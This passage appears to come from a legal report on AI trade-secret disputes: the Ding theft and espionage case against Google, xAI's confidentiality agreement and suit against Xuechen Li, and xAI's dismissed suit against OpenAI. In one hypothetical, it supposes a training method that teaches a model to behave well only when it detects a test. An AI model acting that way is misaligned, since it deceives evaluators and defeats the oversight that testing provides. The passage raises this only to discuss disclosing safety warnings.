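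The defense attacked that last claim. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Google had also marked an image of a cartoon "Confidential". "No one seemed to know what the system was," Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. This was probably the defense's best argument. The Supreme Court in Kewanee had in mind employees who need a secret for their work, and most of those 160,000 people cannot have needed a chip specification. But every employee had signed the same agreement, and the law requires only reasonable measures.

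The two sides also disagreed about the documents' value. A computer science professor from MIT testified for the prosecution that the technology was not public and was extremely valuable. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. A defense expert said that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had minimal value to competitors. Lora Krsulich, another of Ding's lawyers, compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure.

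The puzzle comparison implies too high a standard for a trade secret. A specification that saves a competitor a year of failed designs has value even if the competitor still needs billions of dollars to build anything. Ding had also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's platform. That was a sales pitch, but it suggests he expected the knowledge to be worth something.

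The defense made a stronger point when it noted that Google had patented much of the technology, since whatever a patent discloses is no longer secret. But an internal specification can contain details that the patent leaves out, so jurors had to consider each document separately. The verdict form required them to mark which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. They deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), an average of less than two minutes per document.

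Krsulich also accused Google and the prosecutors of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury. "That is not a crime." She was right about the law. Prosecutors had to prove more than a broken rule for the 105 documents they alleged were trade secrets. They did not ask the jury to treat the other 1,150 as trade secrets, and copying those may have broken Ding's contract without being trade-secret theft. The argument was also risky, because Chhabria had excluded statements that Ding made to the FBI, and he warned the defense that portraying Google and the government as partners put it in "grave danger" of his admitting those statements.

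### Why the theft convictions stood

Section 1832 of Title 18 makes it a crime to take, copy or knowingly receive someone else's trade secret without permission. The defendant must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner.

Fondo told the jury that Ding had not used the documents, passed them to anyone or tried to sell them. Section 1832 requires none of those things. The crime is complete when someone takes a secret with the necessary intent, so the case depended on what Ding intended when he uploaded the documents.

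Within a month of Ding's first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, was emailing him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding uploaded roughly 50 of the trade-secret documents in that period. In 2023 he and the same executive founded Zhisuan, which planned to build software for AI supercomputers, and he uploaded a second batch around that time. Prosecutors told the jury that when potential investors wanted more technical detail, Ding uploaded more documents. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

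Ding's concealment made an innocent explanation harder to believe. He did not tell Google about either company, and he had a former intern scan his badge at the office while he was in China. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president whom he had listed as a reference.

On 29 June 2026 Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. When Ding uploaded the files, Chhabria found, there was "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Earlier that month he had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

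### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding only with theft. In February 2025 they added seven counts of economic espionage under section 1831, one for each category of documents.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stand to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it |
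| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Ding asked the court to dismiss the new charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed anything. Chhabria refused in June 2025. As Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* reports, he held that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

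That broad reading of "benefit" could affect people who are not trying to make money. An engineer who copies design files to warn a regulator does not intend anyone to profit, so section 1832 should not apply to her. But if the regulator belongs to another country, she may know her act will benefit a foreign government, and the federal immunity for confidential reports lists only American officials and attorneys as recipients. Such a prosecution seems unlikely, and Ding's case did not test the point.

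Chhabria had doubts about the espionage theory early on. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved. In his June ruling he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. He still let the charges proceed because an internal Zhisuan memo described marketing the company's services to public universities and city governments.

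The trial evidence had a timing problem, because the earliest evidence of a plan to work with state bodies came from September 2023, at least four months after Ding's last upload in the spring. His presentation citing Chinese national AI policy dates from November. The marketing memo and his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power, date from about December.

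Prosecutors tried to close this gap in two ways. They argued that a jury could infer from Ding's conduct in the autumn that he had held the same plan all along, which Chhabria called "too great a leap". They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his laptop. If that download was a theft, he had the intent when he committed it. The judge replied that each upload had taken new information from Google, while the download only moved what Ding had already stolen. He added at a second hearing that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

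On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, ruling that no rational jury could have found the required intent or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

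Under the ruling, a thief can still commit economic espionage if he plans, when he takes a secret, to sell it to the Chinese state. Section 1831 also covers possessing a secret one knows is stolen, and Ding still had the files in late 2023, but the period charged in every espionage count ended on 17 April. If prosecutors had charged him for still possessing the files in December, they might have avoided the gap, but a court would then have had to decide whether a thief commits a new crime by keeping what he took.

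After the verdict, an FBI official announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) repeated this description. It stopped being accurate less than seven months later, because Ding's remaining convictions are for stealing trade secrets to benefit himself and a private company.

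### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeal

Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison, citing the scheme's sophistication and the need to deter others in Silicon Valley. The defense asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. The probation office, which advises the court, recommended at most six months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

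The gap was wide largely because federal sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for theft to financial loss. Google still had its designs, and there was no evidence that a competitor had used them. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months because Google suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show he intended any financial harm. Loss is an awkward measure for trade secrets, since an owner who catches the thief before he uses them may have little loss to show.

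On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He thought the range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the conduct, and that home confinement was too weak to deter others. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said Ding had hurt people along the way. Less than two weeks earlier, he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding apologized to those he had affected.

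Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Soha both report a fine of $2,500, while NDTV Profit reports $25,000. The lower figure is more likely, because two reports agree on it and Miller writes for a specialist legal news service.

In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. They would have to persuade the appeals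 court that a rational jury could have found the intent that Chhabria thought was missing.

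## xAI v. Li: what an AI engineer's confidentiality agreement says

The jury in Ding's case had to decide whether he stole trade secrets, not whether he broke his promise to keep Google's information confidential. A company that sues an engineer can make both claims. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, did so in August 2025 when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the main clauses of the confidentiality agreement that every xAI employee must sign. These clauses also apply to employees who never took a file, and limit what they can tell outsiders about how xAI builds and tests Grok.

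### What xAI alleges

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and signed the agreement on the day he started. He helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across all of xAI's technology. The table lists xAI's allegations about what happened in the summer of 2025.

| Date | What xAI alleges |
|---|---|
| 23 and 25 July | Li receives about $7 million for company shares, from two sales that xAI arranged |
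| 25 July | He copies files from his work laptop to personal storage, renaming and compressing them first, and deletes his browser history and system logs |
| 28 July | He resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signs a certificate that he has returned everything |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs and demands the files back; Li changes the password of the account that holds them |
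| 14 and 15 August | With his criminal lawyer present, he admits in meetings and in a handwritten statement that he took files and covered his tracks |
| 18 August | He authorizes a search of his devices and accounts but does not supply the new password |

If this is right, xAI discovered the copying after 17 days, far sooner than Google discovered Ding's.

xAI's lawyers paraphrase the handwritten admission and do not quote it. By their account Li admitted taking the files and hiding what he had done, but they do not claim he admitted giving them to anyone. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that he had admitted stealing secrets to bring to OpenAI, which goes further than the complaint does. The difference matters because a criminal case against Li, like the one against Ding, would depend on what he intended.

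The timing of the job offer is also in dispute. OpenAI says it made the offer on 28 July and that Li had accepted by 1 August, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, part of the law firm Beck Reed Riden's running commentary on the case. OpenAI's dates fit xAI's account only if the offer, acceptance and resignation all came on the same day. OpenAI later withdrew the offer.

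xAI did not identify the secrets precisely either. The complaint describes them as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT", which names no file, method or dataset. By the first hearing the accusation was that Li had taken xAI's "entire code base", as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. The contract claims are easier for xAI. It has to show that the files contained confidential information and that Li kept them, but not that any particular file was a trade secret.

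### The definition of confidential information

The agreement defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI. This definition is circular, so what the term covers depends mostly on the examples that follow. They include trade secrets, source code, data, processes, designs, ideas, know-how, improvements and techniques, and a training recipe fits several of these categories.

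The definition also has a catch-all for any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. The catch-all does not cover a parameter count that newspapers have printed, because it is public, or the date of an office party, because a competitor could not use it against xAI.

The agreement's definition of confidential information probably covers bad news about safety. If Grok failed a test of whether it would help someone make a weapon, and xAI told nobody, a competitor could use that fact to win over a worried customer, so an employee who revealed it would arguably have broken the agreement. Under this wording, a safety problem is more clearly confidential when it would cause xAI more embarrassment in front of its customers.

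The clause may be too broad to enforce. In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms that would have kept a securities trader out of his own field for life. A court could take the same view of a promise never to use xAI's "know-how" or "techniques", since almost everything an engineer learns at work is one or the other. SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, publishes a standard employee form that avoids this problem by stating that employees may use general skills and knowledge after they leave. The passages xAI's lawyers quote from its agreement don't include a similar statement.

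### The ban on use and disclosure

The agreement bars employees from disclosing, using or publishing confidential information during or after their employment, except as their job requires or a company officer expressly authorizes. Once they leave, they can rely only on an officer's authorization.

The ban has no end date. That is normal for these agreements but suits AI badly, because a training method that was valuable in 2024 may be common knowledge two years later. A former employee could argue that such information is no longer confidential, but she would risk being wrong.

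The word "use" makes the ban much wider than a promise not to talk. An engineer can use what she knows without telling anyone, just by choosing one setting over another, and xAI would rarely be able to prove she had done so.

The exception for officers is the practical obstacle for a researcher with a safety concern. The researcher needs management's permission to ask an outside expert about a worrying result, and management may prefer to keep that result quiet.

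### Return, deletion and access to personal devices

A departing employee must return all documents, notes and devices that contain confidential information. If any of that information is on a personal computer or account, she must first give xAI a usable copy and then permanently delete her own. She must also hand over the passwords to any company property and give xAI access to her own system "as reasonably requested" to check the deletion.

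These clauses work only if the employee names the right accounts. If he omits some or says he has forgotten a password, the company has to go to court. xAI alleges that Li left out several accounts and said he did not remember a password he had changed seven days earlier.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. The order xAI later obtained prohibited Li from deleting anything related to its confidential information, although the agreement required him to delete it. Lin resolved this by having a forensic examiner find and remove the files. An employee who has kept an internal memo as proof of wrongdoing faces a similar problem, because the contract requires her to give the memo to the company and destroy her copy.

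Personal devices also hold private communications, such as emails to a lawyer or messages to a journalist. The search that Li authorized on 18 August was much wider than his employment agreement. It covered any communication about xAI, its competitors or AI in general, even if nothing in it was confidential. Such a search would reveal whether an employee had been talking to a regulator or an outside safety researcher.

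### Irreparable harm and the termination certificate

Courts normally grant an injunction only when money could not make up for the harm. Each xAI employee agrees in advance that any actual or threatened breach would cause the company immediate and irreparable injury. The employee also agrees that xAI need not post a bond, which is money set aside to compensate a person if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

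Read literally, the clause means that an engineer who keeps an old meeting note has caused xAI irreparable harm. Judges generally treat such a clause as evidence at most, because the parties to a contract cannot decide for a court whether its legal test is met. The clause probably has more effect before a lawsuit, when a former employee is deciding whether she can afford to contest xAI's claims.

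Employees must sign a separate termination certificate when they leave, if xAI asks. In it, they confirm that they have searched for and returned all company documents, and promise again to keep xAI's information confidential. If the confirmation is false, xAI can sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. It sued Li on both grounds and asked for punitive damages.

Both uses of the certificate have weak points:

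- A contract normally needs something in return. xAI alleges that it hired Li in exchange for signing the certificate, but he signed it on his last day. Its better argument is that the original agreement already obliged him to sign.
- To prove fraud, xAI must show that it reasonably relied on what Li told it. It claims that it let him leave without an investigation because it trusted the certificate. But the copying had happened a week before he signed, and xAI's own security software had recorded it.

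Li's certificate did not stop the alleged theft, and a similar statement from Ding did not help Google. Both companies learned the truth from their own records.

### The restraining order

On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until the court can hold a fuller hearing. This one required Li to:

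- surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that an examiner could find and remove xAI's information;
- list every place where he had stored that information, and supply the passwords;
- take no role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor;
- avoid discussing generative AI with any competitor's officers, employees, suppliers, consultants or customers.

The last two limits applied until xAI confirmed that all of its confidential information in Li's possession was gone. This condition gave xAI, a competitor of Li's prospective employer, control over when he could start work, although the whole order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it. xAI had asked for both limits in almost the same words. Taken literally, the ban on conversation covered anybody with a paid ChatGPT account.

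Lin did soften other parts. She let Li buy new devices and open new accounts, and excluded existing ones he had not used since joining xAI. He could also withhold communications with his lawyers if he listed them.

Lin restricted Li's work because of the files he allegedly had, and the restriction would end once they were deleted. It is therefore not a precedent for restraining an engineer who leaves with only what she remembers.

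The order also prohibited Li from possessing, using or disclosing confidential information "as defined in the Agreement". That made the catch-all part of a court order, and anyone who disobeys a court order risks punishment for contempt as well as a claim for damages. Lin directed that Li receive a copy of the agreement so that he would know what the definition covered.

The judge might still not uphold every clause after a full argument. Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order, Bloomberg Law reported, and focused on the risk that it would force Li to incriminate himself.

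### The criminal investigation and the state of the case

The FBI had searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued. According to Beck Reed Riden's account of Li's court filings, agents took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. If he told xAI where he had stored its files, prosecutors could use his answer against him.

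The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath, but could invoke this right question by question. Because this is a civil case, xAI can ask the court to assume that any answers he withholds would have hurt him. Lin also allowed xAI to start collecting evidence from other people and companies.

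Judge Lin scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2025 on whether to replace the temporary order with a longer one. Early in 2026, Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* still described the lawsuit as under way, and in February Beck Reed Riden still referred to an FBI investigation, not a prosecution. In June Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

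### An engineer who remembers a failed experiment

Most engineers who change jobs do not take files. Suppose an engineer who signed the same agreement as Li leaves xAI with no company files on her devices. She remembers an experiment in which her team doubled the learning rate halfway through a training run to save time. The error fell for four days, then rose and never came back down, and the team lost three weeks of computing. A month after she joins a competitor in California, a colleague there suggests trying the same thing.

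The return and deletion clauses don't affect her, since nobody can hand back a memory, but the ban on use does. The result is know-how and also non-public information that would save a competitor three weeks, so it falls under both the examples and the catch-all. As written, the contract prohibits her from warning her colleague, and even from quietly steering the team towards another plan.

Under trade-secret law, it makes no difference whether the engineer wrote the result down. In her favor, a court might doubt, as in Zirvi v. Flatley, that a failure has independent value, although avoiding three weeks of computing on thousands of chips is worth a considerable amount. Merely knowing a secret is also lawful. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Lin's February ruling in the OpenAI case, where she called it well established that "mere possession of trade secrets is not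 sufficient to constitute misappropriation". xAI would have to show that the engineer disclosed or used the result.

California's ban on non-compete agreements protects the engineer's right to take the job. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids, with narrow exceptions, any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Some other states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. A California appeals court rejected that theory in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002) because, as Beck Reed Riden explains, it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Section 16600 still allows ordinary promises to keep real secrets.

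How much she can safely tell her colleague therefore depends mainly on how specific she is.

| What she does | xAI's contract as written | Trade-secret law | California's non-compete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a job training the competitor's models | No breach in the clauses that xAI quotes | Lawful | Protects her |
| Warns that sudden jumps in the learning rate are risky | Possibly a breach | Very likely general skill | Probably protects her, because she could not do her job without such judgments |
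| Says nothing about xAI but chooses a different plan | A breach, if the plan rests on xAI's result | Possibly use of a secret, but very hard to prove | Helps if enforcing the promise would keep her from ordinary work |
| Describes xAI's run, with its settings and the day it failed | A breach | Misappropriation, if the result counts as a secret | Little help |

An engineer's new employer can ask about her past work more freely than she can answer. Lin held in June 2026 that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If the engineer answers in too much detail, she, not the employer, breaks the confidentiality agreement.

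The analysis is the same if the experiment failed in a more dangerous way, for example if a new training method taught the model to behave well only when it detected a test. Other developers would benefit from knowing this before they tried the method, and so would the public. But the clauses that xAI quotes contain no exception for useful warnings, and an engineer who warned a competitor's safety team would still be disclosing the information to a competitor.

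### Immunity notices and reports to the authorities

xAI's lawyers quote neither a notice of the federal immunity for confidential reports nor an exception for reports to authorities. This is weak evidence that the agreement lacks them. Lawyers who sue an employee quote the clauses they say he broke, and they filed the form itself with the court as an exhibit.

xAI's request for exemplary damages and legal fees is slight evidence that the notice exists, because the DTSA denies both to an employer that omitted it. However, lawyers often ask for every available remedy, and any notice could be in a separate policy document.

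American employment contracts commonly include notices and exceptions. SHRM's standard form includes the immunity notice. Some companies also state that nothing in the agreement prevents an employee from contacting a government authority about a possible violation of law or helping with its investigation.

The wording matters even where the law would override the contract, because a worried employee is likely to read the contract first. Legal experts told Fortune (2023) that employment contracts should contain exceptions for reporting wrongdoing to regulators. The payments company Block had pointed to its code of conduct, which protects employees who talk to government agencies, but the code is separate from the contract employees sign when hired. An exception for regulators would not protect an engineer who wants to warn an independent researcher.

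### Contractors, data labelers and testers

People who aren't employees also see confidential information, and xAI runs background checks on contractors who may have access to its data. A contractor's duties depend on whom they signed with. An independent contractor who signs with the developer owes it a duty of confidentiality directly, much as an employee does, and the developer can sue for breach.

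Data labelers, who write or grade the example answers used in training, often work for an outside supplier. The supplier then promises the developer confidentiality, and the labeler promises the supplier the same. If she leaks something, the developer can sue the supplier for breach of contract but usually not her, unless her contract gives the developer that right. The developer can still sue her under trade-secret law if she knew that the information was secret and that she had a duty to protect it.

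This chain also makes it harder to get permission to speak. A labeler who sees a model give alarming answers can ask her supplier for permission, but the supplier normally can't authorize her to disclose the developer's information. Any notice of the federal immunity also has to come from the supplier, as her employer.

Testers need access to models before release. xAI's standard terms for US government customers make any non-public test version confidential and allow for separate terms on its use, which xAI must give to the government's contracting officer for review. An agency employee who tests such a version has probably signed nothing with xAI, so her duty of confidentiality comes through her agency.

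The same distinction applies to red-team testers, who try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. A freelance tester usually signs with the developer, while one who works for a testing company has a duty through that company. Either may break the agreement by publishing an account of how the model misbehaved, even without knowing or revealing anything about its architecture, if the unreleased model is itself confidential.

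## xAI v. OpenAI and Apple v. OpenAI: when a rival that hires staff is liable

A company could do far more with a stolen training recipe than an engineer it hires could alone, and it has more money to pay damages. In September 2025, a month after suing Xuechen Li, xAI sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. Judge Rita Lin, who had restricted Li's work in the first case, dismissed this one twice. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware designs and has got much further, mainly because it accuses OpenAI's managers of seeking its secrets.

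### What xAI claimed

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit on 2 October 2025. Two weeks later xAI filed a longer complaint with more detail about its secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden, it listed:

- Grok's source code and architecture, including its training and fine-tuning, the way it splits text into tokens, and its methods of safety tuning;
- the design of its inference clusters (the groups of GPUs that run the finished model for customers) and the way it shares out work among them;
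- its methods of building data centers, down to cabling, power distribution and cooling;
- business information such as product plans, performance figures and supplier prices.

This covers most of what xAI does, including the safety tuning that an outside reviewer would particularly want to examine.

xAI's theory was that OpenAI had targeted people with access to these secrets, knew or should have known that they had kept xAI's data, and encouraged them to disclose or recreate it. Li had allegedly uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts. Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, had allegedly copied code for the inference clusters to his own device and joined an OpenAI team doing similar work within weeks. A senior finance executive had allegedly taken xAI's expansion plans to a job buying GPUs and building data centers.

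Beck Reed Riden also reports an allegation that Li had used OpenAI's network to open the accounts holding the code. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's first complaint, which accepted that he never joined OpenAI.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI described misconduct by individuals but never alleged that a secret had reached OpenAI. The motion responded to the first complaint, but most of its points also apply to the second.

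xAI had made much of a message in which a recruiter told Li that she was sending him a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage. He allegedly copied the code the next day. In its formal answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder to which Li could not upload anything. xAI itself alleged that the code went to Li's personal account. It also believed that Li had revealed secrets in an interview presentation on 13 July, which OpenAI said never took place. As for Fraiture, xAI's first complaint accepted that he had deleted the code before he started his new job.

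OpenAI requires new employees to agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information. This agreement makes it harder to argue that OpenAI encouraged theft, though it doesn't prove that no employee brought such information in.

OpenAI disputes xAI's account of the finance executive. It says he left because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity at xAI, and had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. He has made his own claim against xAI in arbitration, a private alternative to court. If he is right, xAI publicly accused him of a "corrupt bargain" after he had objected to wrongdoing.

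### The February ruling: hiring is not theft

When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true and considers whether they plausibly show a violation. Lin therefore did not have to decide whose account was right.

On 24 February 2026, Judge Lin held that xAI's allegations were insufficient. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI did not point to "any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time. Courthouse News reports that two of them had kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with an unidentified third party. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, and xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything. Lin thought xAI might have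 a case against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

A company can be liable if it acquires or uses a secret itself, induces someone to take it, or has an employee who uses it at work. xAI struggled to show the third partly because it had already won a restraining order against Li. The order kept him out of generative AI work at OpenAI, which then withdrew its offer. Since he never started, there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used what he took, as Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* points out. xAI probably had no better choice, because waiting for Li to use the code at OpenAI would have risked the harm it feared.

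Lin gave xAI until 17 March to try again. The company asked for six months to look for more evidence, but she refused. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her view that xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued.

### The June ruling: questions, slides and passive receipt

xAI's next complaint concentrated on one event. While OpenAI was recruiting Li, xAI alleged, he gave a presentation that revealed how it had trained Grok 4. The secrets were techniques of post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, and of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports the motive that xAI suggested: OpenAI was "lagging" in these techniques, and its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning.

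Lin dismissed this complaint on 15 June 2026, without permission to file another. She first considered xAI's argument that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking about Li's earlier projects. Employers have to ask what a candidate has trained to learn whether the candidate can train a large model. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Lin calling such questions "a routine part of the hiring process". In her view, the questions alone did not suggest that OpenAI had asked for anything secret.

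OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the presentation could still have encouraged him to reveal more, but only if OpenAI knew or had reason to know that he was disclosing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential". An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, breaks its argument into three steps:

1. Li showed the slide or read it aloud.
2. OpenAI's engineers took "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI, and not a reference to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment process private.
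3. They also understood that the material was a trade secret and not just sensitive.

Each step had an innocent explanation. Under In re Century Aluminum, a 2013 appeals court decision, a plaintiff who faces an equally plausible innocent explanation must offer facts that tend to rule it out, and xAI offered none. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about one in eight.

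The label itself was also poor evidence. xAI's contract makes far more information confidential than trade-secret law protects, and Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". When a company puts that word on nearly everything, the label gives a rival's staff little reason to think that a particular slide contains a trade secret.

Finally, Lin found that even if Li had revealed a secret, xAI had described OpenAI's engineers only as listening to him. The DTSA forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, and Lin held that acquiring requires active conduct. She followed Silvaco v. Intel, in which a California appeals court held in 2010 that nobody acquires a thing inadvertently. A candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets is therefore liable, but doing so does not make the listener liable.

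A company can still be liable for using a secret that a candidate reveals. If OpenAI's engineers had applied a technique that they knew Li had no right to reveal, that use would have been a separate form of misappropriation. But the ruling gives employers a reason to ask general questions and write little down.

The same reasoning might help a safety researcher who receives a developer's internal document without asking for it. On Lin's view, she probably has not acquired it unlawfully. Publishing it could still make her liable for disclosure. A researcher who had asked an employee for the document would be in a much weaker position.

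### Legal fees and xAI's appeal

OpenAI then asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, which a court can award against a company that brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith. Bad faith requires that the claim was objectively specious, meaning roughly that it had no real basis, and that the company had an improper motive. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to ask for any evidence, and that Elon Musk had posted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers received a copy. xAI replied that it had evidence that former employees had taken confidential information (Clough, 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*).

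The court refused OpenAI's request for legal fees on 30 September 2026. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge found the allegations of xAI, by then known as SpaceXAI, insufficient but not objectively specious. An employer with a plausible complaint against a departing engineer can therefore also sue her new company, lose twice, and still not have to pay the other side's lawyers.

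xAI had filed notice of an appeal on 13 July, Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. Lin's view of passive receipt does not bind other judges, and the appeals court could reject it.

### Why use is hard to prove inside a trained model

If xAI had survived the motion to dismiss, it would have had to show that OpenAI used something taken from xAI. In ordinary cases, the product often contains evidence of this. A separate Mondaq article cites Autodesk v. ZWCAD (2015), in which Autodesk accused a competitor of copying its design software. The competitor's programs had the same oddities and bugs, and two teams working independently are very unlikely to make the same mistakes. Anyone who bought both programs could compare them.

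A model's finished weights don't show how it was trained. Each training step shifts every weight a little. A weight that starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.80 may have moved in 30 steps of 0.01 or ten steps of 0.03. Real steps vary in size and direction, and a large model has billions of weights, so nobody can work back from the finished weights to the learning rate.

Comparing two companies' weights wouldn't help either. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a competitor could copy xAI's recipe exactly and still end up with weights that look nothing like Grok's.

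Some of the other secrets on xAI's list would be easier to trace.

| What a rival copies | The trace it leaves | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of a finished program | The same bugs and oddities | Often any customer |
| Method of splitting text into tokens | The same splits, and so the same token counts | Often any customer |
| Network design | The arrangement and sizes of the layers | Anyone with the weights |
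| Weights | Matching numbers | Anyone with both sets |
| Training method | Small effects spread through all the weights | Probably only someone with the developer's records |

The Mondaq article goes further and argues that the problem lies in the models themselves, because even their makers don't understand them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", and a similar admission by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But this is partly a different problem. To find that engineers copied a technique from a stolen file, a court needs to know how the company built the model, and the company has records of that. The court doesn't need to know why the technique makes the model better at mathematics.

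Without those records, a plaintiff can try to argue that the rival developed its product too quickly to have done so without the trade secrets. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive of starting a competitor with WeRide's code. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most companies put it elsewhere. In 2019 a federal court in California granted WeRide a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. The argument would be weaker against OpenAI, which had a large research staff and years of experience and could have reached many of the same techniques by itself.

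### What a developer's records could show

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. For a claim about a training method, three kinds of record would matter most:

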